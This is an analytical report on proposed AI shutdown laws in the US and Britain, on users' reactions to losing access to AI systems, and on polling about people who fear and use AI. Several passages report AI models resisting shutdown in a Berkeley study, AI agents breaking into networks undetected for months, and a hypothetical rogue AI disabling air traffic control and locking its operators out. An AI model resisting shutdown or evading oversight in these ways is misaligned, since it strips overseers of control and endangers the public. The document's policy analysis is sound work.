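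Nguyen is probably too pessimistic. A harness can do little without a capable model, so an agent that has to switch to a weaker model becomes less dangerous, and companies could warn each other to refuse its requests. He also says that a model without a harness can't be rogue, which is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley finding that models of different makes and designs resist shutdown. But he is right that an order to a single company may not stop an agent. Stopping one under the AI Kill Switch Act would require several orders, issued almost at once.

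Downloadable models cause a similar problem. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says that nearly all AI now runs in third-party data centres, where disconnection works. Stopping a copy on somebody's own computer requires remote access to the machine and an owner who hasn't disabled the shutdown mechanism. As downloadable models improve, a switch will therefore cover less of the danger.

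Even if a switch could shut down every AI system, nobody would use it until they noticed a problem. Critics quoted by Arab48 point out that some attacks by AI agents went undetected for months, and the break-ins were largely over by the time they were discovered. A shutdown at that point could only prevent later attacks.

### What would a shutdown law cost?

Thierer mainly objects that the Kill Switch Act could make companies less careful. He says they now compete on safety, and he expects a legal standard to become a "false baseline of safety" that every company meets and none tries to exceed. The law would have this effect only if companies were doing more than it requires and then cut back. That could happen with testing or monitoring, which cost money every year. A company with a better off switch than the law demands would seem to have less reason to remove it.

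He also fears for innovation and cites drones, on which the United States spent years on approvals and paperwork while China came to dominate the market. He told Reason that delivering blood by drone, as companies do in parts of Africa, is illegal in America. That is an exaggeration, because a hospital in North Carolina began flying medical samples by drone in 2019 with federal approval. The comparison also fits the Sanders–Casar bill better than the Kill Switch Act. Drone operators needed permission before they could fly, and the Sanders–Casar bill would likewise require approval first, while the Kill Switch Act would let companies release a model without permission.

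The Act could still discourage investment in another way. A business that builds its products on a model has to consider that the government might switch that model off with no fixed end date. Some businesses would pay for a second supplier, and others might choose a foreign or downloadable model that American officials can't switch off.

A sudden shutdown would also hurt innocent people. The Indian Express notes that power grids and financial systems are closely interconnected, so an abrupt shutdown could spread disruption well beyond the AI system. Mondaq presents the June order against Anthropic's models, which cut off British customers without notice, as a warning to businesses. Supporters can reply that a well-designed law would start with milder steps, such as slowing a system or handing its work to an earlier version. But the Kill Switch Act asks the Secretary of Homeland Security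 only to consider requiring those steps, so critics have good reason not to count on them.

The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air and changed the passwords on its own servers. A switch that needs the company's passwords would then fail, but cutting the power might still work. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says this could make it "trivially easy" to stop a system in a single building.

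A channel for shutting down AI is itself a target for attack, so the headline's claim that a switch could cause a disaster deserves more attention than the scenario. During the June debate on the British bill, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. An enemy that gained control of a national AI switch could turn off hospital and bank systems without breaking into each one. A law that requires a switch would therefore need to make it at least as secure as the systems it controls.

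### Who could be trusted with it?

Thierer calls a mandatory switch over any information system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Americans had a similar debate over a 2010 proposal for emergency federal powers over the internet, which its backers abandoned partly because of concerns about free speech, according to Reason. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. Many people now ask chatbots political questions, so an official who wants to control information has a similar reason to want a switch that shuts them off.

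The Kill Switch Act adds to this worry because it defines loss of control so broadly that a determined Secretary could probably find a covered incident. The company would have to obey the order while it appealed.

The best reply is that the American government already has a shutdown power and has used it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, made this argument about the June export-control order. He found that officials have broad power to control frontier AI on national security grounds, but no consistent legal rules for when to act or what they must show first. A statute could set a standard and a deadline and provide for court review, but it would limit officials only if it replaced the older power. The Kill Switch Act would give a new power to the Department of Homeland Security and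 leave the Commerce Department free to use export controls again.

Sobel's amendment attempts more detailed safeguards. To order a shutdown, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a breach or failure in an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Within seven days of the order, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and take steps to arrange a debate in each House.

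The amendment still has gaps. It spells out a right to go to the High Court when officials take enforcement action, such as closing premises, but not when the minister gives the original order. The operator would presumably have to challenge that order through ordinary judicial review. Enforcement could also begin when a minister reasonably believes that an offence "may be about to be committed", which is a low threshold for entering a private building and turning off its machines.

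### The view that a switch is too weak

Some of the people who most fear AI consider an off switch a poor substitute for a ban. Like Norbert Wiener, they doubt that people would know in time when to turn off a fast machine, and they add that a more capable one might stop them. They think the only safe time to act is before anyone builds such a machine.

Sobel supports both measures. He introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. ControlAI also worked with him on the shutdown amendment. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article in a magazine for politicians, argues that Britain should pursue an international agreement because even the creators of the most advanced systems may be unable to control them reliably.

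The government would not support Sobel's bill either. Figueiredo (2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach", and private members' bills rarely become law in any case.

National borders limit a ban even more than they limit a shutdown switch. A British shutdown order could at least stop a system in London, whereas a British ban on superintelligence would achieve almost nothing if an American company built one. The ban would also do nothing about the systems that broke into other companies' networks in 2026, none of which was superintelligent. It therefore makes sense for ControlAI to pursue a switch for existing systems as well as a ban on building superintelligent ones.

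### Which of these reasons do ordinary people share?

All of these arguments come from politicians, campaigners, academics and people with a commercial interest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that society might eventually want rules about things like mandatory off switches, but this is an executive's guess about the public. There is little direct evidence of what the public thinks, and most of it concerns trust in institutions in general.

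Americans don't much trust the government or companies, the obvious candidates to hold a shutdown power. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew conducted that survey in August 2024, under President Biden. In Pew's 25-country survey in the spring of 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI well and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%), which probably reflects the fact that a Republican was president as much as any settled view of federal power.

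When the Associated Press and NORC asked in September 2026 which political party would do a better job on AI, the most common answer was neither. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the military to develop AI in the public interest, but fewer had that much confidence in the civilian government. None of the main proposals would give universities or the military control of the switch.

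The polls don't show that low trust in government makes people oppose a shutdown power, though it could. In some of its poll questions, the AI Policy Institute mentioned the danger of giving officials too much control, and majorities still supported the policies. Perhaps people trust companies even less. Or they may separate whether a power should exist from whether they like the people who would use it, as most voters do with the police. It would be useful to know whether people would prefer a minister, a judge, an independent regulator or the company itself to hold an AI off switch, but no survey has asked them to choose.

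British evidence relates more directly to Clement-Jones's argument. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that nearly nine in ten people thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The public therefore seems to share his belief in a last resort. However, the question did not distinguish between the government and regulators, and "AI product" could mean a faulty recruitment tool as well as a frontier model. YouGov later found that only a quarter of Britons wanted the industry to regulate itself, which suggests that they also share Lieu's reluctance to rely on companies.

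Qualitative research, which could show how people reason, is even scarcer. The Engagious focus groups reacted to scripted messages, so they are better evidence of which messages people like than of which arguments people would think of themselves. The support among participants who weren't worried about a catastrophe fits Kennedy's comparison with ordinary machines better than it fits fear of extinction.

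No citizens' assembly appears to have considered a shutdown power. The nearest British precedent is a People's Panel on AI, which brought together eleven randomly selected people around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. They asked for citizens to have a central role in governing AI, but they met long before anyone proposed the present laws. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, also before the bills. People who answer a government consultation are far from typical of the public, and many write on behalf of an employer or a campaign.

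There also seem to be no published studies of online comments on the shutdown proposals, so only individual accounts are left. In *Show Me the Off Switch* (2026), Kawika Rogers, a former Marine, described how the Hugging Face breach kept him up at night wondering what ordinary people could use against an AI system that stopped taking orders. He wanted to plan for the most dangerous possibility, as the Marines had taught him. He asked one of the AI tools he uses, argued with it, and checked its answers against the published reports.

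## What did users do when access to an AI system was cut off?

No government appears to have shut down an AI system because people had lost control of it, so there is no direct evidence of how users would react. But people have lost access to AI systems for other reasons. Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, for a few days in August 2025 and permanently in February 2026.

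| | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Italy's data protection authority | The US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | OpenAI |
| Stated reason | Privacy | A reported way past the safeguards | Newer models had replaced it |
| Notice | One day | None | None the first time, two weeks the second |
| Length | Four weeks | 19 days | A few days, then permanent |
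| What users still had | Other AI tools, and ChatGPT itself through a foreign connection | Anthropic's other models and its rivals' | Newer models in the same app |

These cases are mild tests of how people would react to a shutdown, because in each one users still had access to something close to what they had lost.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The Italian authority announced its block on ChatGPT on Friday 31 March 2023, and it took effect the next day. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the privacy concerns.

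Two economists at Monash University in Australia used the block to find out how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 of them were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. A plain before-and-after comparison would mix up the block with anything else that changed that week, such as the approach of Easter, so they subtracted the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy:

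effect of the block = (Italy after − Italy before) − (Austria and France after − Austria and France before)

The preferred measure was whether a user published a release (a packaged version of a program that other people can install) on a given day. On the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish one, which halved their usual rate of 2.4%. The difference was no longer detectable from the Wednesday onwards.

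The 50% fall in releases is based on very few events. Only about 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the drop comes to roughly a dozen fewer releases a day. The margin of error includes falls as small as 10% and as large as 90%. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect, and broader measures of coding activity showed no clear fall in either group.

The economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced this result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and counted a wider range of work. Overall output did not fall measurably in the first week. The central estimate was a slight rise, though the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 4%. Italians did close fewer issues (bug reports and requests on a project's to-do list). On a normal day 1.4% of users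 closed an issue, and the block cut that share by about a third.

Less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT. Among people who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later, the chance of any productive activity on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty, but accept that it may simply have distracted these programmers. Account age is only a rough guide to experience, since a veteran programmer can open a new account.

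*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate analysis of the block, estimated that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The three estimates of the fall are a half, zero and 8.7%, so the safest conclusion is that the block disrupted programming briefly and not very much. One reason is that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. Another is that ChatGPT was only four months old. Programmers rely on AI far more now, so the same block would probably disrupt their work more.

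### Looking for a way round

Many Italians evidently tried to get ChatGPT back. The easiest method was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Google's search index to compare interest in VPNs in Italy with interest in a blend of other EU countries, weighted to match Italy's pattern before the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian interest was 52 points higher than the comparison predicted, and over the week it averaged 21 points higher. Google scores searches relative to a country's own busiest day, so these figures show a big jump by Italian standards, not the share of Italians who were looking for a VPN.

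Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by a smaller amount. The number of Italians entering it through unlisted connections, which are harder for websites to detect and block, rose by about 9% over the week. The number using ordinary connections barely changed.

None of these data identify people who used ChatGPT, and a search for a VPN doesn't show that someone connected successfully. Interest in VPNs faded within days, either because people had found a way in or because they had stopped caring. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so people who got through may have done so mostly at home.

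A VPN only helps if the model is still running somewhere. Italy only cut off access within its borders, but the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials make a company stop the model itself. The Italian case is a better guide to what would happen if Britain blocked a model that runs in American data centres than to a shutdown under the Act. If Britain did that, people would look for a way round the block on the first working day, and a fair number would probably find one.

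### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or a related restricted model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees.

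CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for the general public. But Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whose government had not forbidden them to use the models. Anthropic's other models kept running.

The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, and objected that the results were minor and other companies' public models could match them. The concern was that people might misuse a model that did as they asked. Nobody claimed that Fable 5 had escaped control or resisted instructions. Even so, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the episode when they introduced their bill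 in July.

The models were off for 19 days. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had found the way past the safeguards, and reports that Anthropic then added a filter that stops the method more than 99% of the time. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. For the first week, subscribers could use up to half their usual allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits. Mythos 5 came back for American organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for protecting critical infrastructure.

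Of the three cases, this one looks most like an emergency shutdown. It came without warning or an end date, and users couldn't get around it with a VPN because the models were off everywhere. But the public had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, which is hardly long enough to build a business or a habit around it. Most people who objected had little to lose yet, so their reactions are better evidence of how they viewed the government's behavior than of how much they would miss the model.

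### How people reacted to the order

Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog about AI, linked to Anthropic's statement the next day with the comment "Well this is nuts". The law firm Greenberg Traurig responded more calmly in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Companies that can check nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only their foreign users, so the next order might affect Americans much less, though it would affect everyone else just as badly.

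How foreign governments responded is less clear. They had reason to worry, because the order treated allies and rivals alike. A British engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco lost access, as did everyone in London.

No published poll seems to have asked the public about the order. The closest poll surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, during an earlier dispute over whether Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its technology for purposes such as domestic surveillance. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, and 35% supported it. Respondents also thought, by 47% to 29%, that penalising Anthropic was government overreach rather than necessary for national security.

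These answers are a poor guide to opinion in June, because in February the government wanted a company to loosen its restrictions, while in June it wanted a model kept away from people. Someone who dislikes AI-assisted surveillance could oppose the government in the first dispute and support it in the second. The February poll does suggest that Americans don't automatically side with the government when it invokes emergency powers over AI, even though most of them favour regulating it.

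No poll is available, and online comments are an unreliable substitute. In an invented example, two news sites each sort 19 comments on their story about the order. One finds 12 negative (63%) and the other finds 10 positive (53%). The first could report that people opposed the order, and the second that they supported it.

The comments came from people who read a story on one website and felt strongly enough to reply, so they are not a random sample of the public. Even a random sample of 19 people would have a margin of error of more than 20 points, so both results could easily have come from a public whose opinion had not changed.

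It would also be unclear what "negative" referred to. Commenters who were angry with the government, angry with Anthropic for complying, or annoyed at losing the model would all count as negative. A commenter who praised Anthropic for standing up to the government might count as positive while opposing the order just as much. Repeating the exercise with 19,000 comments would give a tiny margin of error but still wouldn't show how many people approved of what the government did.

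### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users immediately protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite further protest.

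Two papers analyse what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, of which about 57,400 were clear enough to classify.

| What the post mentioned | Lai: share of all posts | Wu: share of posts giving a reason to keep GPT-4o | Wu: share of all classified posts |
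|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment, trust or companionship | 27% | 37% | 15% |
| Work or practical help | 4% | 11% | 5% |
| Rights or choice | 16% | 29% | 12% |

In both studies, more posts mentioned attachment than either of the other two subjects. Some users wrote as if someone had died. One said goodbye to "Hugh", their name for ChatGPT, and another insisted that "Rui" could not exist without GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

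Few of the posts in Lai's study were about work. Only 55, just under 4%, mentioned productivity or handing over tasks. She reports that 13% expressed "instrumental dependency", which sounds like reliance on a tool for work, but her counts for the separate categories imply that most of those posts were about feeling valued or understood. Wu's category also covers more than work, including help with personal decisions and a shared history with the model. People whose work suffered may have had less reason to post about it, because GPT-5 could do much of the same work.

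Complaints about rights were more common than complaints about work. Users wrote that they had paid for a choice of models and that OpenAI had taken it away without asking. Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest. Her evidence is that 16 of the 31 posts using words like "forced" (52%) discussed rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Her argument is plausible, but 31 posts are too few to establish it, and people who already think in terms of rights are also more likely to write "forced".

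Both studies describe protesters, not users in general. People who were indifferent to GPT-4o, or glad to see it go, had no reason to post under #keep4o. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account posted 79 times. The posts in Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. OpenAI said when it announced the retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the demand, because people on the free plan couldn't select the model. The people who still chose it were a small minority of ChatGPT's users, though they numbered several hundred thousand.

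Wu's percentages also need caution because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to classify the posts. So far one person has checked a sample of 200, and only for the reasons people gave. For the six main reasons, that person's agreement with a majority of five AI models ranged from moderate to good, and was weakest for the reason that includes work. Wu has not yet completed similar checks for the protesters' demands.

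Few protesters discussed switching to another service. Only 2% of the posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found little discussion of them. This doesn't show that few people left ChatGPT, because someone who moves to a rival and is happy there stops posting about GPT-4o. Many protesters addressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who received 39% of the replies in Lai's sample.

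Retiring a product is very different from an emergency shutdown. OpenAI could reverse its decision, so protesting made sense, and in August 2025 it worked. A government that had just declared a system dangerous would be much less likely to give in to an online campaign. Users might also feel differently about losing a companion if they believed it could cause deaths, though some GPT-4o users would probably not believe it. Wu records that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added "I hope it dies soon". Remarks like that added to the campaigners' grievances.

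Users also objected to steps milder than cutting off access. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected. In 21% of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, users asked OpenAI to stop or undo interventions of this kind, including safety measures that changed how the model behaved. The graduated scheme in the AI Kill Switch Act relies on similar steps. A user who is attached to a particular model may experience them as losing it, even if lawmakers consider them gentle.

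### Did the protesters also want an off switch?

No survey has measured both support for an off switch and protest over losing an AI system in the same people. Comparing separate counts doesn't show whether the protesters opposed an off switch either. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 6% of likely voters disagreed with having one. More than 150 million Americans voted in 2024, so 6% would be about nine million people. Wu counted 6,270 protesting accounts worldwide, so few that the poll result would look the same whether all the protesters opposed an off switch or all supported it.

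The two positions are also compatible, since a person can want the government to be able to stop a dangerous system and still object when a company retires a harmless one. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe AI under a fair and transparent law, and that this order did not meet that standard. Among the GPT-4o protesters who made a demand, the most common one (46%) was that OpenAI explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. People who want that from a company may well want a regulator to require it.

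In all three cases, people objected to the way they lost access as well as to the loss. Italian developers complained online about the sudden disruption to their daily routine, Anthropic complained that the government had given no proper reasons, and GPT-4o's users complained that nobody had consulted them. An emergency order would almost certainly be as abrupt, since a government couldn't give users two weeks' notice before shutting down a system that was out of control. It could also stop several companies' models at once, which would leave users with no close substitute. None of these cases shows what users would do then.

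The June order was the best chance so far to see whether losing access to an AI system changes people's minds about having an off switch. The AI Policy Institute finished interviewing voters on 11 June, and the order came the following afternoon. Nobody appears to have asked those voters the question again during the 19 days when the models were off.

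## How many people both fear AI and use it?

Between April 2025 and March 2026, more Americans began using AI, and more came to expect it to do harm. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026. It found that 51% had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who had used them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and to create images from 16% to 24%. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%.

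Much of that last change seems to come from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

Millions of people probably use AI even though they fear it. But Quinnipiac did not publish separate results for users and non-users, and the national totals alone are not enough to work out how many people do both.

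### What two percentages can show

Imagine 100 adults who answered exactly as Quinnipiac's respondents did. Counting everyone who did not say "never", 73 have used AI, and 55 expect more harm than good. Those numbers add up to 128, which is 28 more than the number of people, so at least 28 must be in both groups. At most 55 can be, because only 55 expect harm. In general, if a share u of the population uses AI and a share f fears it, then

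max(0, u + f − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(u, f)

If 73% of adults use AI (u = 0.73) and 55% fear it (f = 0.55), then between 28% and 55% do both. If use and fear were unrelated, the figure would be 40% (0.73 × 0.55). The minimum drops to 24% if the 4% who gave no answer about their use were all non-users.

The formula gives a minimum of zero when the two shares add up to less than 100%. Among the oldest Americans in the poll, born between 1928 and 1945, 48% expected more harm than good and at most 46% had used AI, so it is possible that nobody in that generation did both. Among adults born from 1997 onwards, 55% expected more harm than good and 84% had used AI, so at least 39% did both.

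The same calculation for April 2025 puts the share of people who both fear AI and use it between 11% and 44%. Because this range overlaps with the one for March 2026, the totals don't prove that the share rose. It could in principle have fallen from 44% to 28% while use and fear both rose, but that would require a strange change in who fears AI, and an increase is far more likely.

The result also depends on what counts as use. If it means having researched a topic with AI, the minimum overlap is only 6%. In a survey of 5,119 adults in February, Pew Research Center found that 49% used chatbots and 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next twenty years. These shares add up to 89%, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 40%. Verasight, a polling firm, found in June that 60% of Americans felt anxious about the rise of AI and 50% thought it had made their daily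 lives easier, so at least 10% agreed with both.

### Counting the same people

A better method is to ask the same people about both their fear of AI and their use of it, and publish the results together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel, surveyed in June and July. It divides them into non-users, who had not used AI in the past month; light users, who had used it at most a few times; and heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day.

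Overall, 39% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. Of the 21% who had not used AI in the past month, 54% were pessimistic, which comes to 11% of all adults. The other 28% of adults who were pessimistic had used AI in the past month. From the totals alone, this overlap could have been anywhere from 18% to 39%. About seven in ten pessimists were therefore users.

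Counting only daily users gives a smaller number. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. In the survey, 27% used AI every day, and 48% of those daily users were worried about it. So about 13% of American adults use AI daily and worry about it. Rutgers did not use a random sample, so this figure is less reliable than Annenberg's.

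Rutgers also found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Some of that anger could be a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed while the survey was under way. The totals are weak evidence of whether angry people use AI. 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, but almost all of the angry 30% could in theory be among the 28% who had not.

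### Are users less afraid than non-users?

Usually they are, but the size of the gap varies widely. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found the largest differences, in a survey of people aged 14 to 29.

| Survey | Feeling or belief | Frequent users | Everyone | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | Worried about AI | 48% | 50% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 29% | 39% | 54% |
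| Gallup, ages 14–29 | AI makes me anxious | 28% | 42% | 60% |
| Gallup, ages 14–29 | AI makes me angry | 18% | 31% | 59% |

Part of the variation arises because the surveys compared different groups. Rutgers compared daily users with all adults, including the daily users. In that survey, 27% of adults used AI daily and 48% of those users were worried, which implies that about 51% of everyone else was worried, a gap of three points. Annenberg's gap of 25 points is between heavy users and people who hadn't used AI at all. Measured against all respondents, the gap is two points in the Rutgers survey, ten in Annenberg's and fourteen for anxiety in Gallup's.

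Differences between the questions probably explain some of the rest. Annenberg asked people to weigh AI's benefits to the country against its harms, so users who worry about AI but expect it to do more good than harm don't count as pessimists.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that, in a May poll with Morning Consult, the 18% of adults who used AI several times a day differed from all adults by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. The network is a policy forum, and AI companies are among the sponsors of the gala where it presented the results. Two-thirds of these frequent users supported a local AI data centre, compared with 34% of all adults. In Annenberg's survey, by contrast, only 17% of heavy users supported new data centres in their area and 60% opposed them, almost the same as among other people.

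Annenberg offered a neutral answer and counted less intensive users as heavy users, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference. Careless respondents could also widen the gap, because someone who always clicks the most positive answer would appear to be a constant user who trusts AI and wants a data centre nearby. Annenberg's results are safer to rely on.

Even if people who use AI fear it less than non-users do, that doesn't mean using it calms them, because frightened people may avoid it. But fear does not seem to be the main reason people avoid AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked non-users about five reasons for not using chatbots, and six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, ahead of concerns about privacy and accuracy. The list didn't include fear of AI's effects on society, though.

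Annenberg could run a stronger test, because 1,241 of the adults in its summer survey had answered the same questions in February and March. It could check whether people who started using AI more became less pessimistic, but its published results don't include that comparison. Between the two surveys, the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, perhaps partly because schools and colleges had closed for the summer. Pessimism about AI's effect on the country didn't change by more than chance could explain.

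Users and non-users differ less about safeguards. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults, in which 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in government services and 79% wanted one in medical and mental health care. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at the university, said he was surprised that daily users and people with a positive view of AI also wanted regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

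People can want to deal with a human without fearing AI. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may want a human only because an automated phone line frustrated them.

### Young people

Young adults are among the heaviest users of AI and are also the most pessimistic about it. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults under 50 used chatbots, compared with about four in ten of those aged 50 to 64. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 14% expected a positive one. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

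Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 members of Gen Z in February and March, according to The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn't feel great about it* (2026). About half used AI at least weekly (22% daily and 29% weekly), much the same as in 2025, and 19% never used it. Meanwhile, the share who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27% to 18%, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt anxious held steady at 42%.

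In Gallup's figures, if 60% of the 19% of young people who never use AI are anxious about it, anxious non-users make up about 11% of all young people. The other anxious young people, who make up 31% of all young people, use AI at least occasionally. Nearly three-quarters of anxious young people therefore use AI. By the same calculation, about 20% of all young people use AI and are angry about it.

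Daily users have also become less positive about AI. In a year, the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points, to 38%, and the share who felt excited fell by 18 points, to 44%. Gallup concluded that negative sentiment was rising even among frequent users, but its figures for daily users don't quite support that, because their anxiety and anger barely changed. Most of the additional anger came from young people who use AI less often or not at all.

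These results show why comparing age groups can mislead about whether using AI makes people fear it. Young adults use AI more than older adults and are more pessimistic, but among young people, those who use it most are the least anxious. Comparing men and women would mislead in another way. Pew found that similar shares of both used chatbots, but 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. Something other than whether people use chatbots must explain that difference.

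Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on research with Bentley University, found a similar change among adults. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and a new high of 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% recorded in 2023.

The 39% is well below Quinnipiac's 55%, largely because the Bentley–Gallup survey let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did. The survey does not break down opinions by AI use, but the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI grew from 64% to 70% in two years. Feeling more knowledgeable about AI evidently did not make the public warmer towards it.

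### Hope and fear in the same person

Ambivalence is more specific than both fearing AI and using it. It means holding strong positive and strong negative views of the same thing at once. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% were at least somewhat excited about AI and 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. But only 6% were very excited and 38% very concerned, and those two groups might not overlap at all, so strong mixed feelings could be rare even though mild ones are common.

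People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than those who said they knew hardly anything to be very concerned about it (50% to 31%) and far more likely to be excited (44% to 12%). At least 23% of the first group must have been both excited and concerned.

The largest body of interviews on the subject comes from Anthropic, which sells AI. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 people in 159 countries. Claude also sorted their answers into categories.

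About 67% of respondents had a positive view of AI overall, but only 11% expressed no concern about it, and the average person raised 2.3 separate concerns. Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm exist together within each person rather than dividing people into camps. For instance, a lawyer in Israel used AI to save time on contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided.

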